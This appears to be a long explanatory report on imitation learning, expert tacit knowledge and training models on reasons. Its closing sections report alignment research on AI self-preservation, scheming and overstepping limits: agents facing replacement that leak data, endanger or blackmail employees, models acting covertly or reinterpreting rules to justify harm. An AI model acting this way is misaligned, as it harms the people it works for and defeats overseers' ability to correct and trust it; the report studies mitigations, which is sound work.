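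To fix the remaining faults, the researchers went beyond cloning. They altered some recorded paths by up to half a metre and 60 degrees, which created examples of drifting and recovering much like Pomerleau's. They also penalised the network for overlapping with other vehicles or leaving the road. The real records contained no collisions, but some of the altered paths ran into other cars, so the network could learn from the penalty. They switched off the imitation part of the training formula for a random half of the examples.

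The final version recovered in all 20 tests on the bend. It hit the parked car in only 10% of the parked-car trials, some of which left too little time to avoid it. It also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

On 10,000 recorded examples, the pure copy nevertheless predicted the human drivers' paths more accurately than the final version, which drove far better. The Go networks showed the same mismatch between predicting experts and performing well.

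### Adding rewards for the hardest situations

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined cloning with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Their objective adds together the two formulas from the start of this report:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The reward $R$ is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. For example, a car 0.4 metres from another vehicle receives −0.6. The reward omits most of what makes driving good, such as keeping up with traffic, so the policy has to learn that from the demonstrations. The reward has more influence in situations that the demonstrations rarely cover.

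The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. A separate model ranked the segments by how likely they were to lead to a crash or near miss. Lu and colleagues trained four kinds of policy on the hardest tenth and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
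|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and rewards | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, adding rewards cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method and by 55% compared with plain cloning. Across all segments, the better imitation method had slightly fewer failures than the policy trained on imitation and rewards, but the difference could be due to chance. The combined policy also covered less distance, which may explain some of its safety. But in a smaller experiment, a modest reward for progress made the car go considerably further without a major increase in failures.

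The other vehicles in the simulator replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. In 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined method, and 6 of 40 of the better imitation method, the car left its recorded path and a replayed vehicle then hit it. Some of these crashes might not have happened on a real road, where other drivers can brake.

The human drivers presumably completed nearly all these segments without a crash. The rewards therefore brought the imitation model closer to the drivers' performance, and the study gives no evidence that it surpassed them.

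### Robots that practise

A robot that folds laundry can practise in the real world more safely than a car can, because dropping a shirt does no harm. The robotics company Physical Intelligence builds models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The models learn from demonstrations by people who operate the robots by remote control.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company improved one such model. The company first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then on further demonstrations of a particular task, such as making espresso. The robot then attempted the task itself. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator took over to correct a mistake.

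A second network learned from these attempts to predict how many more steps the robot would need to finish. Suppose it predicts 400 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The robot got 100 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps, so its actions were better than expected and can receive the label "positive". Actions that fall short of a set threshold receive the label "negative".

The model then trained on all the records, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. The operators' corrections were always labeled "positive", on the assumption that the operators were right. When the robot works, it always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went with good progress. This is still imitation, but each record now includes information about results.

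When making espresso and folding varied laundry, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as a version that had learned only from demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Some of the gains came from practice without corrections. Two rounds of it raised the number of T-shirts and shorts the robot folded per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot often left a T-shirt's collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, brought its success rate to 97%. For assembling boxes, the company used both corrections and unaided attempts. Output fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for large mistakes, but think even expert operators can't improve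 details such as overall speed by taking over.

These comparisons are only with earlier versions of the model. In *RL Token*, from the same company, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) compared a robot with its operators. They kept the large model fixed and trained a small network by trial and error to adjust the large model's proposed movements during the hardest few seconds of a task. For driving in a screw, this raised the success rate from 20% to 65%.

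Half of the trained robot's attempts to plug in an Ethernet cable were faster than every human demonstration. The original model often approached the socket, backed off and tried again. The trained robot pushed the connector in smoothly or, if that failed, pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstration had shown. A version trained only on the operators' corrections, using DAgger, succeeded about as often but was much slower.

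This system clearly surpassed the operators it had first learned to imitate, but they were working by remote control. They could probably have plugged in the cable faster with their own hands, and most people know that wiggling a connector helps.

Some of an operator's slowness can be removed without using rewards. Oh, Domae and Yagi (2026), in *EgoSpeedUp*, recorded people doing two tasks by hand and adjusted the timing of each phase of the robot demonstrations to match. Plain cloning on the adjusted demonstrations cut the time for a successful attempt by 36.5% and raised the success rate by an average of 25 percentage points. Higher speed can also expose weaknesses in a copy. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), one copy matched its expert at normal speed but succeeded 31 percentage points less often at double speed, although the demonstrations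 covered both speeds.

Skills learned by imitation can also transfer to new equipment. The Decoder reports that a later Physical Intelligence model folded T-shirts on an industrial robot for which it had no folding demonstrations. It succeeded 80% of the time, which the company says matches the success rate of experienced operators using that robot for the first time.

### Driverless cars in service

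By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US areas. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. The company estimates that human drivers in the same places would have had 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower than the human rate.

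The human figure comes from police records, which Waymo adjusted because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. The company also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It couldn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The adjustment for unreported crashes and the choice of comparison both affect the exact percentage, but neither seems likely to explain a difference this large.

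An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It also found that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers overall, with 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but in Austin they had more of these crashes than human drivers did. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, though they cover a different period and a different kind of crash.

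These results show that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on those roads, which is the weakest of the four senses of "exceed". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A perfect copy of one sober, attentive driver would also be safer than average, so the results can't show whether the cars have surpassed the best human drivers. Waymo has used an attentive, unimpaired driver as a standard in other research, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate.

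The comparison also leaves out freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026, citing repeated incursions into construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

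Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second pause of the year. The California ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's record on city streets, but that record isn't evidence that its cars are safe on freeways.

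### What caused the record and the incidents

The evidence doesn't show whether imitation contributes to Waymo's low crash rate or to its cars' problems in construction zones. It could contribute to the problems, since closures are rare in ordinary driving and a model that copies human drivers would have few examples to learn from. In the two Waymo papers, researchers trained driving models on human demonstrations and found plain cloning inadequate. But the papers describe research models from 2018 and 2022, and don't establish how much the software in service in 2026 relies on imitation.

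A car might enter a closed lane because its sensors missed the cones, its map showed the lane as open, or its planning software made a poor choice. The software might have learned that choice from people, from rewards or from neither. The reported facts fit all these explanations. The low crash rate also has several possible causes, including sensors that cover every direction and a driver that never gets tired.

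Lu and colleagues could isolate the effect of rewards because they gave each policy the same recorded situations in the same simulator. To do this on real roads, a company would need two fleets that made similar trips and differed only in how their software had learned. Both fleets would also have to drive a long way, because injury crashes are rare. If one fleet had Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other had a rate 38% lower, each would have to drive about 130 million miles, by a standard statistical calculation, to have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. Engineers would probably have updated the software in both fleets long before then.

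## What experts can and cannot say about their reasons

The engineers who trained driving models could fill some of the gaps in their recordings because they knew what a car should avoid, such as hitting a parked vehicle. In other kinds of work the aims are less obvious, and an expert's behaviour fits many different sets of values, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. To find out which values guide a triage nurse, a hospital could have the nurse explain each decision, and give the system the explanations along with the demonstrations. The nurse would have to know the reasons and be able to put them into words.

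Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but usually can't say how they recognise it. This is tacit knowledge, which is what someone knows how to do but can't fully put into words. A nurse who sees at a glance that a patient is seriously ill may have knowledge of this kind.

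### Steps that surgeons leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview methods for drawing out the decisions behind skilled performance. An analyst takes the expert through the task and asks what they were deciding at each step. Researchers have used the results to count what experts omit when they explain a task without this help.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching junior doctors how to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed each surgeon and used the answers to draw up a list of 26 steps and another of 16 decisions, such as how hard one can push the camera without causing harm. All three surgeons had a reputation as outstanding teachers, but they had left out much of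 both lists:

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues think that practice makes a skill automatic, so experts lose conscious access to its parts. A simpler explanation is that a surgeon in the middle of a procedure won't tell a beginner everything. The researchers also asked each surgeon for a full description afterwards to guard against this, but the percentages come from the films. The lists may also be unreliable, because they came from the same three surgeons and a single analyst.

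A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), compared three experts' teaching with a master list of actions and decisions that other surgeons had helped create. The experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the throat that lets a patient breathe. They omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. When an analyst interviewed them later, they described 44% of the list unprompted and 66% with prompting.

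*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) found that surgeons who described an emergency artery repair without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Only one surgeon had the full cognitive task analysis interview, so the study is weak evidence of how well such interviews work in general. Proponents of the method, such as Yates, Feldon and Clark in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, give "about 70%" as a general rule for complex tasks. The surgical results roughly agree, but each study covers one procedure and no more than about ten surgeons.

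These studies count what experts leave out, not what they are unable to say. Every item on the colonoscopy lists is something a surgeon described in an interview. Knowledge that no interview could draw out would not be on the lists, so nobody could count it as missing. The studies are therefore good evidence that ordinary explanations are incomplete and that careful questions recover part of the rest, but they can't measure how much tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense, remains.

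The information recovered in the interviews does seem useful. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* notes that teaching based on cognitive task analysis consistently works better than experts' unaided explanations, and attributes the benefit more to specific information than to how teachers present it. The interviews take a lot of work, though. The colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours.

Better prompts may help experts explain their reasons. *Getting Inside the Expert's Head* (2018) describes a study of doctors leading the treatment of trauma patients, which combined interviews with eye tracking and identified five mental processes behind expert performance. A hospital could likewise show a triage nurse a recording of where the nurse had looked. If the nurse kept glancing at patients' faces, an interviewer could ask why, and might learn that the nurse was checking for pallor, which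 the hospital's form doesn't record.

### Confident but mistaken explanations

People also give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. The classic evidence is a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly all denied it.

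Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the process that led to their choice, but infer a likely cause from common beliefs about why people do such things. In several experiments, outsiders who knew only the situation guessed the same causes that the participants reported. On this account, a nurse's explanation of a decision will be correct when the usual explanation happens to be true, but the nurse will sound equally sincere whether or not it is.

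The shoppers were not experts, and the stockings did not really differ, so the experiment doesn't show how often a nurse would make this mistake. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, even if they explain it poorly later. This is a reason to have the nurse think aloud during triage instead of defending a rating the next day. But thinking aloud can't reveal a step that the nurse performs without attention, and the colonoscopy surgeons left out most of their decisions while thinking aloud.

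### Writing down the steps behind tutors' replies

Another approach is to skip the expert's explanation and have a language model work out the steps from what the expert did. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring for first to fifth graders. It used an existing set of 700 short conversations, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Each conversation came with the reply a novice tutor had sent and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

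The researchers who collected the conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and summarised their answers as three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step had a list of options. Cho and colleagues compared this guidance with steps written by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. In one version, GPT-4o was given no conversations and wrote the steps from its existing knowledge of teaching. In the other two, it was given 320 conversations with both the novice's and the expert's replies. One of these allowed any number of steps, and the other required exactly three.

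In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to pupils in 122 new conversations. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each read one kind of guidance or none, then replied to five pupils. GPT-4o rated the replies in both experiments from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. In the first experiment, it also rated how human they sounded.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' shortfall from experts |
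|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Steps the experts stated | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, any number | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, exactly three | 0.62 | 0.46 |

In both experiments, replies written with the steps that GPT-4o drew freely from the conversations scored higher than replies written with the experts' own steps. The difference was about 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and 0.52 when novices did, and both differences were statistically significant. Novices with GPT-4o's steps scored slightly higher than the experts, but the margin of error runs from 0.61 points worse to 0.78 points better, so the novices may not have matched the experts. When GPT-4o had only one to three conversations to draw on, replies written with its guidance scored near or below the experts' level. With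 many more conversations, the scores rose and then levelled off.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the model uncovered tacit knowledge that the experts had struggled to express, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. Most of the advantage of the model's steps over the experts' steps was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant in either experiment. Under GPT-4o's steps, tutors begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had read them opened with something like "Good try". The experts had also mentioned encouragement, but only as one of many options. They could evidently say that it mattered, but the interviews did not show how regularly they gave it.

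The form of the guidance may also explain part of the result, since a list of instructions is easier to follow than a set of menus. When GPT-4o had to fit its advice into three steps, the advice no longer had a significant advantage over the experts' version. Asking the expert tutors to write instructions for beginners would have made the comparison fairer.

The guidance also didn't have to come from these experts, since general tips on correcting students, from the websites of two American colleges, led to replies that scored about as well overall. Replies based on the steps drawn from conversations scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, which suggests that the steps contained something specific to teaching mathematics. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with two newer models from Anthropic, the steps written with the conversations were not significantly better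 than those written without them. Those models may have already learned from their training text what good tutors do.

GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first experiment and scored everything, so it might have favoured its own style. A model from another company, xAI, gave broadly similar scores. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings had a correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The scoring is therefore less reliable for usefulness, which matters more for learning. No pupil took a test to show whether the replies had helped.

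### How much written criteria leave out

Cho and colleagues compared two sets of written steps. To find out what any written description misses, one has to compare it with a system that learns directly from the examples. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this with 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts. These were judgements that people had made in the ordinary course of things: editors accepted papers, programmers merged code into a project, and readers voted for jokes. The researchers divided them into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields and tried to predict them in three ways:

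- Programs checked properties that a computer can test, such as whether new code passes its tests.
- Written criteria were added to the programs. A language model scored each text on qualities such as "every inference warranted", and a second model combined the scores.
- A full model trained on the texts and the judgements themselves, and could also use the scores.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a text people favoured above one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that words capture is then

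$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}}-0.5}$$

For votes on short stories posted to Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria account for 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, of what the full model could predict. The full model did not capture everything that influenced the voters.

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law as whole fields, but about 72% on one software task and 74% on one mathematics task. In creative writing and academic peer review, they captured only 61% to 66%. The researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the preference in votes on jokes. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%, depending on the task.

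Criteria predicted the choices of editors and prize juries better than the votes of crowds, and the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64% of the preference behind prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. This pattern fits what the sociologist Harry Collins calls "collective tacit knowledge", meaning norms that a community holds jointly and changes too often to write down. But the correlation between the gap and the number of people is moderate (0.46) and comes from 28 tasks.

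### Other explanations for the gap

A gap like this could simply mean that the researchers had missed some criteria. They used four different methods to find criteria and kept going until new ones stopped helping. On the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that an endless search would reach only 0.668. To estimate the value of criteria nobody had found, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If the last round of searching raised accuracy by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of the criteria it proposed were new, the remaining gain should be at most about

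$$G\mu+G\mu^2+G\mu^3+\dots=\frac{G\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, only about 0.001 would remain. This estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first, so it could miss a rare but important one.

Spangher and colleagues also tested these explanations:

- **Poor wording or a poor judge.** Improving the wording of the criteria as far as possible would add at most 0.05 to the AUC, and a perfect model to apply them at most 0.031. Neither closed the gap.
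- **A poor way of combining the scores.** Several other statistical methods did no better with the same criteria.
- **Irrelevant clues.** The full model might have learned from the length of a text or the time someone posted it. The researchers removed the influence of dozens of such clues. For the Reddit stories, they estimate that 34% to 43% of the preference still lay beyond the criteria.
- **Memory.** The full model started from a language model that might have seen some of the texts before. The gap was no larger for texts that were old enough to have been in its training data.

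These checks make the gap hard to dismiss, but they don't prove that it consists of tacit knowledge, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They drew on more than 53,000 existing criteria and on proposals from language models, but no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and a good fiction editor might have written better ones. Two people who read stories and articles from the gap noticed that many were clear, surprising or original, but found it hard to describe these qualities precisely enough for a model to detect them.

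### What happens when a system follows the stated criteria

The gap affects which texts a system would choose. When the criteria and the full model disagreed about which paper in a group would be among the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. When they disagreed about accepted answers to mathematics questions, it was right only 1.4 times as often.

The researchers then had language models write 18 responses to each of many prompts, and ranked them by both methods. On average, the response ranked first by the full model was at about the 70th percentile in the ranking by criteria, but the response ranked first by the criteria was at only about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. In one case, a story full of dialogue and rising tension ranked higher by the criteria, while a quieter first-person account with a more distinctive voice ranked higher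 by the full model. Spangher and colleagues conclude that choosing by stated criteria loses some of the unstated preference, while choosing by the full model keeps more of the stated one.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the design, because the full model could use the criteria's scores, but those scores were produced without using what the full model had learned. The researchers compared the rankings but didn't ask people which generated responses they preferred or train a model on either ranking. The result gives reason to expect that training on written criteria alone would produce competent work that lacks something readers value, but it doesn't show how much would be lost.

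### Putting more into words

The two studies' results are compatible, though they seem to disagree about whether a model can put an expert's unspoken knowledge into words. Cho and colleagues found that words drawn from experts' behaviour can be better guidance than the words the experts supplied. Spangher and colleagues also had language models read examples and propose criteria, but a model trained on the examples still predicted people's choices better than the criteria did. Models can recover some of what experts leave unsaid from their behaviour and write it down, but they have so far learned other parts only from examples.

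How much of an expert's reasoning can usefully be put into words depends partly on the reader. "Misdirection" is a useful criterion for jokes only to someone who already knows how jokes work. When Cho and colleagues used an older, weaker model, the steps it wrote from the conversations were less helpful than the experts' own. Future models may therefore be able to put more expertise into words and make better use of written explanations. People also need shared background to apply written criteria consistently. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules didn't.

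Asking experts for their reasons can bring out facts missing from the record, which no analysis of their behaviour can do. The tutors' conversations were text, so GPT-4o could read nearly everything the tutors had seen. But no amount of inference from the triage file would reveal that the nurse was responding to pallor, though the nurse might say so if asked. Examples help with preferences that people find tedious or difficult to spell out. In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) had 12 people delegate web tasks, such as planning a trip, and found that showing the system how to do a task captured their preferences better than describing it. The system turned each demonstration into a list of steps that the person could then correct. The study was small, but a hospital could take the same approach by having a model propose rules from the triage file and asking the nurse what the rules miss.

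### Reasons that justify and causes that produce

Even a complete set of rules that predicts the nurse's decisions might not contain the nurse's reasons, because "reason" can mean either the cause of an action or a consideration that would justify it. The nurse who orders a heart tracing for every patient with chest discomfort may do so out of habit. In that case, habit is the cause, but the chance of finding a heart attack might justify the test, whether or not the nurse thought of it.

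Nisbett and Wilson's evidence shows that people can be wrong about what caused them to act, but a mistaken report of a cause may still contain a good justification. Some judges have admitted that they decide a case by hunch and work out the legal reasoning afterwards. A higher court can still examine whether the written reasoning supports the decision. Similarly, if the nurse says that the tests find heart attacks, the hospital can count how many they find among young patients at low risk. If they find almost none, the justification fails for those patients, even if the nurse was sincere. Other justifications, such as fairness between patients, have no outcome to check them against.

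Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the experts' "thinking process", but their experiments test only whether the steps it gave are good advice. The tutors may never have gone through those steps, since many ways of thinking would lead to the same replies. Spangher and colleagues' full model has the opposite limitation, because it predicts what people will favour even if the cause is fashion or prejudice. To remove irrelevant clues, the researchers had to decide which influences reflected the quality of a text, partly by asking a language model, because the records of people's choices couldn't show this.

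A system meant to do better than the nurse has to separate the causes that justify a decision from mere habits. Stated reasons can help, but they may conflict with the demonstrations. Suppose the nurse says that a patient should have a heart tracing only when the risk is high enough, but the file shows that the nurse orders one for everybody. A system that learns from both will get contradictory lessons about low-risk patients, and someone has to decide whether the explanation or the habit is wrong.

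## Experiments in teaching a model the reasons for behaviour

A hospital that wants software to learn a nurse's reasons must first get the nurse to state them, and experts often leave out much of what guides their decisions. Developers who want a language model to behave honestly have an easier job, because they can write the reasons themselves. Several developers have tested whether training on those reasons makes a model behave better in situations that its training examples don't cover.

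### Training on the written rules

Some developers set out how a model should behave in a document called a model spec or constitution. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's latest constitution discusses the trade-off between clear rules, which are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", and judgement, which can adapt to new situations. A constitution that relies on judgement has to give reasons, because a model can't take into account considerations it has never encountered.

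Earlier training methods used these documents only to produce or score examples. The model never saw the rules and had to work them out from the examples, as a copy of the triage nurse would. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this wastes data and leaves the model unsure about borderline cases. Its alternative works as follows:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
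2. Put the relevant rules in the prompt, have a model answer requests, and keep the reasoning in which it refers to the rules.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted.
4. Apply reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can read the rules.

The third step is ordinary behavioural cloning, except that the demonstrations contain reasoning as well as answers.

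OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research later used this method against scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. They wanted the model to behave well for the right reasons, because a model merely penalised for cheating might learn to hide it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for another, in tests that differed from the training tasks. But the training also made the models more likely to notice that they were in a test, which by itself reduces covert actions. In conversations typical of real use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. These figures compare models before and after training, so they don't separate the effect of the written rules from that of the examples.

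### Two explanations of the same cheese preferences

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to keep the demonstrations the same and change only the reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with a model's preferences among cheeses. Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning.

The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained them by the value of affordable, accessible things, and the other by a liking for American culture. The researchers then had a language model write a large and varied set of documents discussing each spec, and trained one copy of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on each set. Finally, they fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which an assistant stated its cheese preferences.

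The two copies differed on subjects the conversations never mentioned. The first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Similarly, a hospital might train one copy of its software on documents saying nurses order heart tracings to find heart attacks, and another on documents saying nurses order them to avoid complaints. Both copies could then learn from the same triage file and still behave differently in a case the file didn't cover.

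Both stages are still imitation, because the model learns to predict the documents in the same way as it learns to predict the conversations. The documents matter because the conversations leave the choice of value open. Suppose a learner is deciding between two values, $V_1$ and $V_2$, that might lie behind a set of demonstrations $D$. Bayes's rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(V_1\mid D)}{P(V_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid V_1)}{P(D\mid V_2)}\times\frac{P(V_1)}{P(V_2)}$$

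If both values lead to the same cheese choices, the first fraction on the right is 1, and no amount of cheese data will change the odds. The documents change the last fraction, which represents what the learner believed beforehand. A neural network's behaviour here resembles the result of this calculation, though the network doesn't carry it out. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the documents supply the assumption about a person's values that behaviour alone can't.

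### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues then tried a more serious problem, in which a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations with one question and one answer, very different from an agent working through a mailbox. Li and colleagues compared the full method with the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, which uses demonstrations with reasoning but no documents:

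| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents improved the first model greatly and the second modestly. Combining documents with demonstrations worked much better than using either alone. Training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning also gave better results than training only on demonstrations with reasoning.

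More demonstrations can make up for missing documents, at least for one model. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer when the demonstrations included reasoning. But with the largest sets, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misconduct with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. These ratios also don't count the training text in the documents, which totalled 41 million tokens.

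### Rules with and without reasons

A longer spec might help simply because it covers more cases. Li and colleagues therefore wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required. The second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second.

Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced misconduct. Reasons were better at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. A hospital could make the same comparison with two versions of its triage manual, one that lists more kinds of chest pain and one that explains the purpose of the rule about chest pain.

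A later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), found almost no benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. The study trained gpt-oss-20b, a model with 20 billion parameters, on three constitutions that shared five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived most of the rules from American interests. For example, the third told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

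The models learned these reasons well enough to cite them when asked about their choices. But the three models differed little from one another on tests of honesty and misconduct, or after further training that rewarded them for breaking a rule. All three learned to break the rule, usually arguing first that it didn't apply. Teaching reasons had prevented a similar misuse in Li and colleagues' experiment.

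The results may differ because the two studies gave different kinds of reasons. Someone who avoids harm only to protect a country's reputation has little reason to avoid harm that nobody will hear about, whereas Li and colleagues explained why each rule was worth following. The later training also worked directly against the rules, which is a harder test. And Khursheed and colleagues ran the initial training only once for each constitution, so chance could have hidden a small effect. Their study is still evidence against the idea that a model will keep a rule if given any reason at all for it.

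### Demonstrations that include ethical reasoning

Anthropic tried to correct similar misconduct in its own models. In its tests, the AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In their first attempt, described in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

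The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt. The most effective instructions were to think about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of responses, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on the second set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

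To see how reasoning could help a model that learns by imitation, write $e$ for the explanation in a response, $a$ for the action that follows and $s$ for the situation. Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of both, which splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(e,a\mid s)=\log \pi(e\mid s)+\log \pi(a\mid s,e)$$

The first part teaches the model to raise the relevant consideration, and the second teaches it to act accordingly. The right action varies between scenarios, but a consideration such as "this would deceive the people I work for" applies in many of them. A model that has learned to raise it may also do so in an unfamiliar scenario, and then choose an action that fits. Without the explanations, the model could satisfy the training formula by learning a narrower rule, such as not touching a competitor's files.

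This account is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The extra instructions also called for openness and deference to people, so they may have changed what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself. A stricter test would keep every action the same and remove only the explanations.

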